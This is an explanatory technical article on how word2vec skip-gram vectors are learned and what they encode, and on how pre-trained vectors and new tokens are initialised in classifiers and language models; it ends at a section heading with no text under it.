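# Word2vec vectors as a starting point for text classifiers, and what fine-tuning leaves of their meaning

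## Skip-gram word vectors and the embedding layer

Word2vec, a method that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, turns each word into a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A program learns these lists from a large body of unlabelled text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A word's list is called its word vector, or embedding. It is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

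Skip-gram builds on a view held by linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal its meaning. This view is now called the distributional hypothesis. Word2vec made it fast to apply. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported that an optimised program on a single machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

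The vectors are commonly used in text classifiers, programs that assign a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. A classifier learns from examples labelled by hand, which are scarce. In a few thousand reviews, many words appear only once or twice, too rarely for the classifier to learn much about them. Vectors already learned from billions of words (pre-trained vectors) give it a starting point. Training on the labelled examples (task training) can then leave these vectors unchanged (frozen vectors) or adjust them along with the rest of the classifier (fine-tuned vectors). Fine-tuning fits the vectors to the task, but it may also overwrite some of the general meaning that made them useful. To judge what is lost, we need to know what the vectors captured before fine-tuning, which depends on how skip-gram, the better known of word2vec's two methods, learns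 them.

### The embedding layer is a lookup table

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text model begins by replacing words with vectors. Its first layer, the embedding layer, holds a table with one row per word of the vocabulary. A toy version with four words and three numbers per word might look like this:

| Row | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) |
| 2 | good | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) |
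| 3 | bad | (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) |
| 4 | plot | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) |

For the input "good film", the embedding layer only copies row 2 and then row 1 and passes them to the next layer.

Textbooks often describe the same layer as a matrix multiplication, which sounds more elaborate and gives the same result. Write "good" as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else: (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying this by the table means weighting each row by the matching entry and adding up:

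0 × (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) + 1 × (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) + 0 × (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) + 0 × (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5)

Multiplying by the zeros removes every row except the second. Rong (2014) points out in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* that the operation essentially copies one row of the matrix. In practice, software copies the row directly, because with a vocabulary of 692,000 words and 300 numbers per word, the full product would take more than 200 million multiplications, nearly all by zero.

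The matrix form still helps explain training because it shows that the table is an ordinary set of weights. Gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, can adjust them like any others. Rong derives a gradient for the table that is zero in every row except that of the input word, so a training step leaves the rows of absent words unchanged.

### From running text to word pairs

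Skip-gram fills its table by learning to predict the words around a given word, and the correct answers are already in the text. The program slides a window along the text and pairs each word, called the centre word, with each of its neighbours in the window, called context words. With a window of two words on each side, the middle word of "the film was surprisingly good" gives the four pairs (was, the), (was, film), (was, surprisingly) and (was, good). The last word gives two, (good, was) and (good, surprisingly), and the whole sentence gives fourteen.

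A skip-gram training pair does not record which word came first. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) notes that distance matters only because the program picks a new window size at each position, at random between one and the chosen maximum. With a maximum of five, an adjacent word always forms a pair, and a word five places away does so one time in five.

Skip-gram gives every word an input vector, v(w), which represents it as a centre word, and an output vector, u(w), which represents it as a context word. Goldberg and Levy suggest using two vectors because a word such as "dog" rarely occurs near itself, so the pair (dog, dog) should get a low score. If "dog" had only one vector, that score would be the vector's dot product with itself, which can never be negative. Practitioners usually discard the output vectors after training and use the input vectors as the rows of a classifier's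 embedding layer.

### The softmax objective and its cost

The score of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The basic version of skip-gram turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Training looks for the vectors that make log p(c | w), averaged over the corpus, as high as possible.

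The sum in the denominator takes the most computation. To learn from one pair, the program has to score the entire vocabulary and then, as Rong shows, adjust every word's output vector in proportion to the error in that word's predicted probability. Mikolov and colleagues put typical vocabularies at between 100,000 and 10 million words, and a large corpus contains billions of pairs. They considered two alternatives. Hierarchical softmax arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and replaces the single choice among all words with a series of left-or-right choices, about twenty for 692,000 words. Negative sampling is simpler, and most of the theory concerns it.

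### Negative sampling, term by term

Under negative sampling the model no longer has to pick the right context word out of the whole vocabulary. It only has to tell real pairs from made-up ones. For each real pair (w, c) the program draws k further words at random and pairs each of them with w as a false example. The quantity to maximise is then

log σ(u(c) · v(w)) + Σ log σ(−u(n) · v(w)),

with the sum running over the k random words n. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1, and one can read the result as the estimated probability that a pair is real.

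The first term is always negative and rises towards zero as the score of the real pair grows. Each term in the sum rises towards zero as the score of a made-up pair falls, because the minus sign reverses the sign of the score. Both parts are necessary. With the first term alone, training could succeed trivially by giving all words the same long vector, so that every pair, real or made-up, scored high.

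Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real pair worked well for small corpora and that 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones. They acknowledged that negative sampling, unlike the closely related noise contrastive estimation, does not approximate the softmax probabilities, but they wanted good vectors and did not need those probabilities.

This example works through a single update using vectors with two entries, the real pair (good, film) and one random word, "tractor". The starting values are in the table below. The score of the real pair is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) = 0.599. The target for a real pair is 1, so the error is 0.599 − 1 = −0.401. The made-up pair (good, tractor) scores 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622. Its target is 0, so the error is 0.622.

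By Rong's update equations, each output vector moves by minus the learning rate times its error times v(good). The vector v(good) moves by minus the learning rate times the sum of the output vectors, each weighted by its error. With a learning rate of 0.1 the result is:

| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v(good) | (1.000, 0.500) | (0.971, 0.529) |
| u(film) | (0.200, 0.400) | (0.240, 0.420) |
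| u(tractor) | (0.600, −0.200) | (0.538, −0.231) |

This step raised the estimated probability for (good, film) from 0.599 to 0.612 and lowered the one for (good, tractor) from 0.622 to 0.599. It takes less computation than the softmax because it updates only three vectors instead of the whole vocabulary. Training consists of billions of such steps.

### Correcting for word frequency

Word frequencies are extremely uneven, and word2vec corrects for this in two ways. The first adjusts how often each word is drawn as a random word. Mikolov and colleagues tried drawing words in proportion to their frequency and drawing all words equally often, then settled on a compromise in which the chance of drawing a word is proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4. A word a thousand times as common as another is then drawn about 178 times as often. The exponent was not derived from theory.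 Mikolov and colleagues reported that it beat both alternatives significantly on every task they tried, while Levy and Goldberg, working on Wikipedia a year later, reported only somewhat better results on some semantic tests.

The second correction, subsampling, thins out the frequent words in the text. A pair such as (France, Paris) is informative, and (France, the) is hardly so, since "the" occurs near almost everything. The program therefore discards each occurrence of a word with probability

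1 − √(t / f),

where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold, typically 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses 98.6% of its occurrences, and a word at 0.01% loses 68%. Words at or below the threshold lose none.

The main benefit of subsampling frequent words is faster training. Mikolov and colleagues trained 300-number skip-gram vectors on a billion words of news and tested them on analogy questions such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?". With negative sampling using five random words per pair, subsampling cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 and raised accuracy from 59% to 60%. With fifteen random words, it cut the time from 97 minutes to 36, and accuracy stayed at 61%. Their claim that subsampling makes the vectors "significantly more accurate" is better supported by other results. Accuracy rose from 47% to 55% with hierarchical softmax, and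 from 27% to 42% with fifteen-word negative sampling on a separate test that used phrases such as "Toronto Maple Leafs".

### What the vectors encode

The individual numbers in a finished vector have no fixed meaning, because rotating all input and output vectors together leaves every dot product, and therefore the objective, unchanged. The dot products do have a meaning, which Levy and Goldberg (2014) derived in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

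Suppose the corpus gives N pairs in all, of which N(w) have w as the centre word, N(c) have c as the context word, and N(w, c) have both. The program meets (w, c) as a real pair N(w, c) times. It also meets it as a made-up pair about k · N(w) · N(c) / N times, if it draws the random words in plain proportion to frequency. Call the dot product x. The part of the total objective that depends on x is

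N(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · (N(w) · N(c) / N) · log σ(−x).

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = log [N(w, c) · N / (N(w) · N(c))] − log k.

The first logarithm is the two words' pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure linguists had used for decades. It compares how often the words occur together with how often they would if they occurred independently. PMI is zero when they occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often.

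Suppose that, out of a million pairs, "good" is the centre word in 2,000 and "film" is the context word in 5,000. By chance, the two would be paired 10 times. If they are paired 40 times in the corpus, their PMI is log 4, or 1.39. With k = 5, the best dot product is 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22, and σ(−0.22) is 0.44. This equals 40/90, the share of real pairs among the 40 real and 50 made-up pairs of "good" and "film" used in training.

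Imagine now a table with a row for every word, a column for every context word and the PMI, less log k, in each cell. Skip-gram with negative sampling approximates this table as the product of two much thinner ones, the input vectors and the output vectors. It never builds the large table, which is why the title of the paper calls the factorisation implicit. (The power 3/4 changes the definition of PMI slightly and leaves the argument intact.)

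The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. In practice the vectors are far too short. Levy and Goldberg had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table had about 36 billion cells. With k = 5, skip-gram missed the best possible value of the objective by 39.3% when each word had 100 numbers and by 7.1% when it had 1,000.

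Getting closer to the optimum did not reliably give better vectors. Long sparse rows taken from the shifted table, with negative cells set to zero, came very close to the optimum. They did slightly better than skip-gram on one set of analogies (64.4% against 61.6%) but much worse on a set about grammar (46.6% against 61.9%). Levy and Goldberg suspected that this was because skip-gram gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. That left open which of the many possible compressed versions of the table skip-gram arrives at.

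An answer, for a close approximation of word2vec, came a decade later. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the objective with a simpler formula that matches it closely while the vectors are small, as they are early in training. They also fixed how heavily each word pair counts. The simplified problem is one they could solve on paper from start to finish. Its target is a table with cells

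(P − Q) / (½ (P + Q)),

where P is the probability of the pair and Q is what chance predicts. For pairs near chance this is almost the PMI. For pairs that never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity and the new quantity is only −2. Ordinary least-squares compression of the PMI table spends most of its capacity on these absent pairs, and that is why it works so badly.

Training picks up the directions of the new table one after another, strongest first, until it has used all the vectors' dimensions. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography (the nearest words were names such as "jones" and "scott"), government and geography. Directions learned late in training made no sense to a human reader.

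The tests support the theory. Trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 numbers per word, word2vec answered 68.0% of the analogies correctly. Directly compressing the new table gave 66.3%, compared with 8.4% for the PMI table. The simplified model scored 65.1% with a single vector per word, so separate input and output vectors seem to matter less than the (dog, dog) argument suggests. The theory covers only this single-vector set-up, and the experiments were small by current standards.

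### Nearest neighbours, and why opposites are among them

The standard way to compare two word vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. To check these similarities, researchers rank word pairs by cosine and compare the ranking with human ratings. In the Wikipedia experiment of Karkada and colleagues, the rank correlation for word2vec was 0.744 on MEN and 0.698 on WordSim353, two well-known sets of ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

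Cosine similarity compares the input vectors of two words, but the skip-gram objective only multiplies input vectors by output vectors. Words therefore become similar indirectly, through the contexts they share, so words like "good" and "bad" can end up with similar vectors despite their opposite meanings.

"Good" and "bad" both fill the gap in "the film was ___", "a ___ idea", "really ___ weather" and "___ news". Suppose they occurred with the same context words in exactly the same proportions. Then PMI(good, c) would equal PMI(bad, c) for every context word c and, if the factorisation were exact, v(good) · u(c) would equal v(bad) · u(c). The difference v(good) − v(bad) would therefore be orthogonal to every output vector. Since the output vectors span the space, the difference would be zero, and the two words would have the same vector.

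Real text does separate "good" and "bad" a little. "Award" presumably appears more often near "good", and "refund" near "bad". But these contexts are far fewer than the ones the two words share as everyday adjectives of judgement. Nothing in the training indicates that swapping one for the other reverses the meaning of a sentence. Words such as "not" don't help, because skip-gram treats "not" as just another context word, and it occurs near both. "Good" and "bad" are about the worst pair of words to confuse in sentiment classification, and Yoon Kim's 2014 work on sentence classification used them in a well-known illustration of what fine-tuning changes.

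The reasoning is less rigorous outside the ideal case. Goldberg and Levy called the intuitive explanation, that shared contexts produce similar vectors, "very hand-wavy". Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that the objective produces large dot products between the vectors of similar words.

### Where analogies come from

Word2vec became famous because differences between its vectors can stand for relations. For example, if you subtract the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and add the one for "France", the closest word is "Paris". No part of the training objective rewards this, and theorists took some years to explain it.

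*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh et al., 2018) proves that, for skip-gram with negative sampling and a perfect factorisation, an analogy holds over a set of word pairs exactly when a certain adjusted PMI between the two words is the same for every pair. The proof does not explain why a language should meet this condition, or what happens with short vectors.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. They assume that each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. For example, being royal multiplies a word's chance of appearing near "throne" by the same factor for men and women. PMI is a logarithm, which turns products into sums, so the row for "king" in the PMI table is a contribution from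 "royal" plus one from "male" plus those from its other attributes. Subtracting the row for "man" and adding the row for "woman" gives the row for "queen". This is exact within the model, and it also holds for short vectors once they have about as many numbers as there are attributes.

Korchinski and colleagues concede that words with several senses, such as "bank", do not fit their model. They tested its predictions on vectors built from Wikipedia counts, using 19,544 analogy questions. In one test, they deleted from the table all the direct co-occurrences of the pairs behind an analogy (for the gender analogy this would mean "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on). Accuracy hardly fell, because the relation also shows in the counts for thousands of other words, which occur more with one member of each pair than with the other.

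Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended this from yes-or-no attributes to continuous ones in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and this alone implies that the twelve month vectors lie on a closed loop. The loop appears both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. It remains even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, again because the use of so many other words varies with the season.

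Analogy scores are only a rough measure of meaning. The standard test excludes the question's three words from the possible answers, which removes some of the most likely mistakes. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) also cites a 2017 objection by Anna Rogers and colleagues that success depends heavily on how closely related all four words already are, so the test may not measure analogical reasoning at all.

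### Other kinds of vectors

CBOW (continuous bag of words), the other word2vec method, does the reverse of skip-gram, predicting the middle word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. GloVe, a competing method from Stanford, first counts co-occurrences over the whole corpus and then fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also begins with an embedding layer, but it then recomputes each word's vector from the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

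Some of the mathematics carries over to the transformer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show that training a model to predict the next word also implicitly factorises a table. Each column stands for a whole preceding passage instead of a single context word, and each cell records whether a given word ever follows that passage. As in word2vec, training learns the strongest directions of the table first. Their analysis assumes that the vector for each passage can take any value, whereas a real transformer has to compute it from the words.

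## Loading pre-trained vectors into a model

Pre-trained vectors are loaded into a classifier's embedding layer before task training begins. Once someone has chosen a set of vectors, a program looks up each word of the task's vocabulary in that set and copies any vector it finds into the word's row of the layer. It fills the remaining rows some other way and, if necessary, rescales the numbers. Mistakes at any of these steps are easy to overlook, because the classifier will still train without giving an error.

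### Choosing the vectors

Most users download vectors instead of training their own. The best-known set covers 3 million words and phrases and was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, loaded it into a network that slides filters over a few neighbouring words at a time. Kim also briefly tried vectors that Ronan Collobert and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The Google News vectors did far better, but Kim could not tell whether the training method or the corpus was responsible.

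Training vectors on more text does not always improve a classifier much. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, started text classifiers from vectors made with an improved form of CBOW. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 82.5% with vectors from about 20 billion words of Wikipedia and news, and 82.7% with vectors from 630 billion words of web text. The move to web text helped GloVe vectors more, raising accuracy from 66.6% to 84.2% at sorting questions by type and from 75.7% to 78.0% at judging sentences from film reviews.

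The other consideration is whether the vectors were trained on text like the task's. In *Applications of Online Deep Learning for Crisis Response Using Social Media Information*, Nguyen, Joty and colleagues (2016) sorted tweets about the 2015 Nepal earthquake into kinds such as damage reports and offers of donations. Tweets are short, informal and full of abbreviations, so the team trained its own 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on tweets about disasters and fine-tuned them for the task.

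Using vectors trained on tweets is a sensible choice, but Nguyen and colleagues reported no comparison with news vectors, so the study does not show that this choice improved results. Their description of the corpus can't be right. They give 57,908 tweets and 9.4 million tokens, or about 162 tokens per tweet, when tweets were limited to 140 characters. They also give a vocabulary of 20 million words, which is more than the number of tokens in the corpus.

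### CBOW or skip-gram: the Google News vectors

Kim wrote that the Google News vectors came from CBOW, but Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they came from skip-gram. Both accounts can't be right, and it matters which is wrong because so many studies of pre-trained vectors use this set.

Google's *word2vec* release page does not name the training method, but two details on it make skip-gram a natural guess. For the phrases in the set, the page cites the 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues on skip-gram. It also offers a second set of vectors, for people and other named entities, in a file with "skipgram" in its name.

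Mikolov answered the question in word2vec's online discussion group. Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, a documentation page for the vectors, quotes him: "The training was performed using the continuous bag of words architecture". It also reproduces his training command, which includes the setting "-cbow 1". Kim was therefore right, and results obtained with the Google News vectors are CBOW results. The command also sets three random words per real example, a window of five words and a subsampling threshold of 0.00001, and it leaves out words with fewer than ten occurrences. Training took about nine hours.

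The Google News vectors were trained with CBOW, but they may still be a fair guide to skip-gram vectors. CBOW did worse than skip-gram in early comparisons, but *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (2020) traces the gap mainly to a bug in how standard programs, including the official word2vec code, updated CBOW vectors. With the bug fixed, the two methods did about equally well on a range of tests. The Google News vectors are older than the fix, so they are presumably somewhat worse than corrected CBOW vectors would be.

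### Matching the two vocabularies

Coverage is the share of the task's distinct words that have a pre-trained vector. Kim listed the counts for seven data sets, from which the last column follows:

| Data set | Distinct words | With a Google News vector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, positive or negative) | 18,765 | 16,448 | 87.7% |
| SST-1 (film reviews, five grades) | 17,836 | 16,262 | 91.2% |
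| SST-2 (film reviews, two grades) | 16,185 | 14,838 | 91.7% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 21,323 | 17,913 | 84.0% |
| TREC (types of question) | 9,592 | 9,125 | 95.1% |
| CR (product reviews) | 5,340 | 5,046 | 94.5% |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 6,246 | 6,083 | 97.4% |

So 2,317 words in MR have no vector. Such counts give a word that occurs once the same weight as a word that occurs a thousand times. According to O'Reilly's *Word2Vec from Google News*, the Google News set lacks the common words "a", "and" and "of", although it has "the", "also" and even the misspelling "mispelled". Three of the seven words in "a film of great wit and charm" are therefore missing, so it is worth measuring coverage over the running text as well.

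Some words are missing only because they are written differently in the two vocabularies, and the lookup needs an exact match. Google's sample output lists "Yangtze_River" and "Yangtze_river" as separate entries, so capitalization matters. If a program lower-cases the reviews first, "Paris" gets the vector stored under "paris", if there is one. If the vectors come from lower-cased text, the first word of nearly every sentence fails to match unless the program lower-cases it. The underscores join the words of a phrase into one entry, which a classifier that splits its text at spaces will never look up.

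Tokenisation, the splitting of text into words, has to match too. Kim's vocabulary contains "ca", "wo" and "n't", the parts of "can't" and "won't". If a set of vectors stores "can't" as one word, that vector goes unused, and "ca" may be given a vector that mostly reflects the abbreviation for California. Numbers can be mismatched in the same way. Lebret and Collobert (2013), in *Word Embeddings through Hellinger PCA*, lower-cased their corpus and replaced every run of digits with "NUMBER". Nguyen and colleagues replaced each digit in their tweets with "D", each user name with "userID" and each link with "HTTP". The year 2015 is therefore "NUMBER" under the first scheme and "DDDD" under the second.

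The remedy is to preprocess the task's text in the same way as the text the vectors were trained on. In 2017 Mikolov and colleagues made this easier with their vectors by doing almost no cleaning and tokenising with a public script. Listing the task's most frequent words that have no vector is a quick way to spot a mismatch.

Once the words match, the program copies their vectors into the table and can discard the rest of the set. The full Google News set holds 900 million numbers, while a table for the words of MR holds 5.6 million. The table can also include words outside the task's training data, which is useful when new text contains them but causes problems if the other rows are fine-tuned.

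### Filling the rows of missing words

A missing word still needs a row. Filling all these rows with zeros would make the words indistinguishable, so Kim filled them with random numbers, drawn evenly from the range −a to a. The variance of such numbers is a²/3. To match the variance of the pre-trained vectors, one therefore sets

a = √3 × (standard deviation of the pre-trained numbers).

For example, a standard deviation of 0.37 gives an a of 0.64. Kim reported slight improvements from matching the variance but gave no figures. Matching probably helps because the classifier's filters add up weighted entries from several neighbouring words. A vector with much larger entries than the others would dominate the sum, and one with much smaller entries would hardly affect it.

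Random vectors have the right size but no meaning. The exclamation mark had no pre-trained vector, and in the frozen half of one of Kim's models, its nearest neighbours were "2,500", "entire", "jez" and "changer". Kim's fully frozen model kept the random vectors frozen along with the pre-trained ones, so the network had to work with arbitrary codes for the missing words. A program can instead freeze the pre-trained rows and train only the rows of missing words.

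FastText, a successor to word2vec from Facebook, can often avoid the random draw. It learns a vector x(g) for each sequence g of three to six characters, and represents a word as

v(w) + (1/n) Σ x(g),

where the sum runs over the word's n sequences. The misspelling "wonderfull" shares most of its sequences with "wonderful". Even without a v(w) of its own, it gets a reasonable vector from the second term.

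### Setting the scale

Pre-training does not fix how large the numbers in a vector should be, and different methods produce quite different ranges. Lebret and Collobert normalised the whole table E with the formula

Ẽ = λ (E − mean of E) / (standard deviation of E),

which gives the numbers a mean of zero and a standard deviation of λ. They did this to avoid saturation. Many networks pass their sums through a function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 0.5 its slope is 0.79. At 5 it is 0.0002, so almost no error signal gets back through it and the layers below hardly learn.

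Lebret and Collobert tested the factor λ on two tasks, fine-tuning the vectors in both. They compared their own vectors, made with Hellinger PCA, with several published sets of the time. None of the vectors came from word2vec. Hellinger PCA counts which words follow which and compresses the table of counts. For judging film reviews, with 25,000 labelled training reviews, λ = 0.1 worked best for every set. For tagging the names of people, places and organisations in news text, λ = 1 was better for the Hellinger PCA vectors. They attributed the difference to the architecture, because the review network kept only each filter's highest value over a whole review, while the tagging network labelled every word.

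Changing λ does not affect cosine similarities. Subtracting the mean changes them, but only slightly if the mean is already close to zero.

### Raw GloVe vectors in a transformer

The wrong scale can cancel all the benefit of pre-training. In *On Initializing Transformers with Pre-trained Embeddings*, Kim, Balasubramanian and Kang (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. (The first author is Ha Young Kim, not the Yoon Kim of the 2014 study.) They initialized the embedding layer with random numbers, GloVe vectors as downloaded, or rescaled GloVe vectors, then trained it with the rest of the model. Translation is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

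| Task | Training examples | Random | Raw GloVe | Rescaled GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (accuracy, %) | 67,000 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| MNLI, inference between sentences (accuracy, %) | 393,000 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| Multi30k, German to English (BLEU) | 29,000 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| IWSLT2017, German to English (BLEU) | 206,000 | 31.8 | 28.7 | 31.9 |

Raw GloVe vectors scored lower than random numbers on all four tasks, although the gap on SST-2 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Rescaled vectors scored highest on all four. Their lead over random numbers is convincing on Multi30k, which has the least training data, and fairly convincing on SST-2, but it is within the noise on MNLI and IWSLT2017.

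The random numbers followed a standard recipe, Xavier initialisation, which draws them evenly between −√(6/(N + D)) and √(6/(N + D)) for N words with D numbers each. For the 7,800 German words of Multi30k and 300 numbers per word, the limits are about ±0.027 and the standard deviation is 0.016. The GloVe numbers ran from −3.9 to 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.37, about 23 times as large. To rescale them, Kim and colleagues replaced each number x with

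x* = (x − m) · s(random) / s(GloVe),

where m is the mean of the GloVe numbers and s stands for standard deviation. This is Lebret and Collobert's formula with λ set to the standard deviation of the random numbers, here 0.016.

Kim and colleagues offered two explanations for the poor results of the raw vectors. The first is that large starting values cause saturation, which slows training. The second applies only to transformers, whose attention layers take no account of word order by themselves. The original design therefore adds a second vector, called a position encoding, to each word vector. The position encoding depends only on the word's place in the sentence, and its entries are sines and cosines with a standard deviation of 0.67. Before the addition, the model multiplies the word vectors by √D, where D is the number of entries in each vector. For 300 entries, this factor is 17.3.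 Random and rescaled vectors then have a standard deviation of 0.27, while raw GloVe vectors have one of 6.39. This is nearly ten times that of the position encodings, which are almost lost in the sum.

To separate the two effects, they trained the Multi30k model with and without position encodings. These are the results when training could change the word vectors:

| Starting vectors | BLEU without positions | BLEU with positions | Best epoch without positions | Best epoch with positions |
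|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.6 | 37.3 | 9 | 12 |
| Raw GloVe | 31.9 | 34.1 | 19 | 20 |
| Rescaled GloVe | 31.2 | 38.7 | 9 | 12 |

Kim and colleagues left open which effect matters more, but the table suggests that lost position information explains most of the lower score, while the scale itself explains the slow training. Without position encodings, the raw vectors did as well as the rescaled ones and better than random numbers. They fell behind only when position encodings were added, which raised their score by 2.2 points and the others' by at least 7.5. The raw vectors needed about twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) with or without position encodings. With position encodings, they were still improving when training stopped at epoch 20, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

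Rescaling has a drawback, because the position encodings can then obscure the word vectors. Adding position encodings to raw GloVe vectors left accuracy on an analogy test at 87.3%, but adding them to rescaled vectors reduced it to 12.9%. The test probably exaggerates what happens inside the model, because it appears to have skipped the multiplication by 17.3. Without that step, the encodings' standard deviation would be about 42 times that of the word vectors, compared with 2.5 times in the model's real input.

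Kim and colleagues tested whether pre-trained vectors help only because their numbers have a convenient distribution. They shuffled the rows and columns of the table, which keeps the same numbers but means each word loses its own vector. They used vectors from the embedding layers of BERT and T5, two language models from Google, and not GloVe. Shuffling lowered the score every time. With BERT vectors, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.8% on SST-2 and from 66.3% to 61.0% on MNLI, close to the 60.9% for random numbers. With T5 vectors, it fell from 82.0% to 77.6% on SST-2. For GloVe, the evidence that meaning helps is that rescaled vectors did slightly better than random numbers with the same standard deviation.

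The BERT vectors also worked better outside the Xavier range. Their standard deviation was 0.04 to 0.05, a few times that of the random numbers, and shrinking them to the Xavier range cut MNLI accuracy from 66.3% to 60.3%. It seems best to measure the standard deviation of any downloaded vectors, including skip-gram vectors, and to try two or three values of λ.

### New tokens in language models

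Language models have a problem similar to missing words. Their vocabularies consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the models can represent any word. But a model trained mostly on English may split a Hindi word into several tokens, which makes Hindi text slower and more expensive to process. Developers therefore add tokens to trained models. Each new token needs a row in the embedding layer and another in the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens.

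By default, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers software library starts every new token at almost exactly the mean of the existing vectors. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that this wipes out all distinctions between the new tokens. A common alternative is to start each new token at the average of the vectors for the pieces into which the old vocabulary would have split it.

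Static word vectors can help here without entering the model. In a method called FOCUS, which *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, the starting vector of a new token is

e(new) = Σ α(i) e(i),

a weighted average of the model's own vectors e(i). The weights α(i) add up to 1 and depend on how similar the tokens are in fastText's vectors. Since the fastText numbers only decide the weights, their scale cannot upset the model in the way that raw GloVe vectors did.

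Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, compared more than 20 ways of initializing vectors for 25,600 new Hindi tokens in a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They trained each version for 50 steps and measured its prediction error on held-out Hindi text. The default mean gave an error of 5.527. The best version of FOCUS, which uses static vectors, gave 3.276, but averaging the vectors of the old tokens that make up each new one gave 2.806 without any outside vectors. FOCUS may have been at a disadvantage because Joshi and colleagues used ready-made Hindi fastText vectors, whereas the original recipe trains them on text split into the new tokens.

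Scale also mattered here, because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, has a length of only 0.71. Stretching the averaged input vectors to the typical length of existing Hindi ones lowered the error from 2.806 to 2.753, but stretching the output vectors too raised it to 2.914. The best combination, which also gave longer pieces more weight in the output layer, lowered the error to 2.722. Its advantage over the default on a Hindi knowledge test shrank from 25 points after 500 training steps to 6 points after 3,500.

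*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes expanding a vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 125,000 by averaging alone. The researchers expected no benefit from more elaborate methods and did not test any. *Token Distillation* (2025) covers learning the new vectors by gradient descent instead, for instance by training only those vectors on text that contains the new tokens.

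Static vectors help more when the model's original tokens represent a language poorly. In *LGSE*, Teklehaymanot, Fazlija and Nejdl (2026) worked with Amharic and Tigrinya, two Ethiopic-script languages that XLM-R, a multilingual language model, covers badly. They split words into meaningful parts, averaged the parts' fastText vectors and used a learned matrix to convert the result into XLM-R's vector space. They then trained the model further on text in each language and tested it on rating the educational quality of texts. Accuracy in Tigrinya was 75.2%, compared with 72.4% for FOCUS and 69.9% for random starting vectors. In Amharic the figures were 77.8%, 76.5% and 70.8%. The lead over FOCUS may partly reflect the different way of splitting words, because the FOCUS model kept XLM-R's original tokens. They also did not try a plain average of the original tokens' vectors, the method that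 beat FOCUS in Hindi.

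## Choosing between frozen, fine-tuned and random vectors

When training a classifier, one can start with pre-trained word vectors and either freeze or fine-tune them, or start with random vectors and learn them from the labelled examples alone. In most software, the choice takes a line or two of code.

### What the choice depends on

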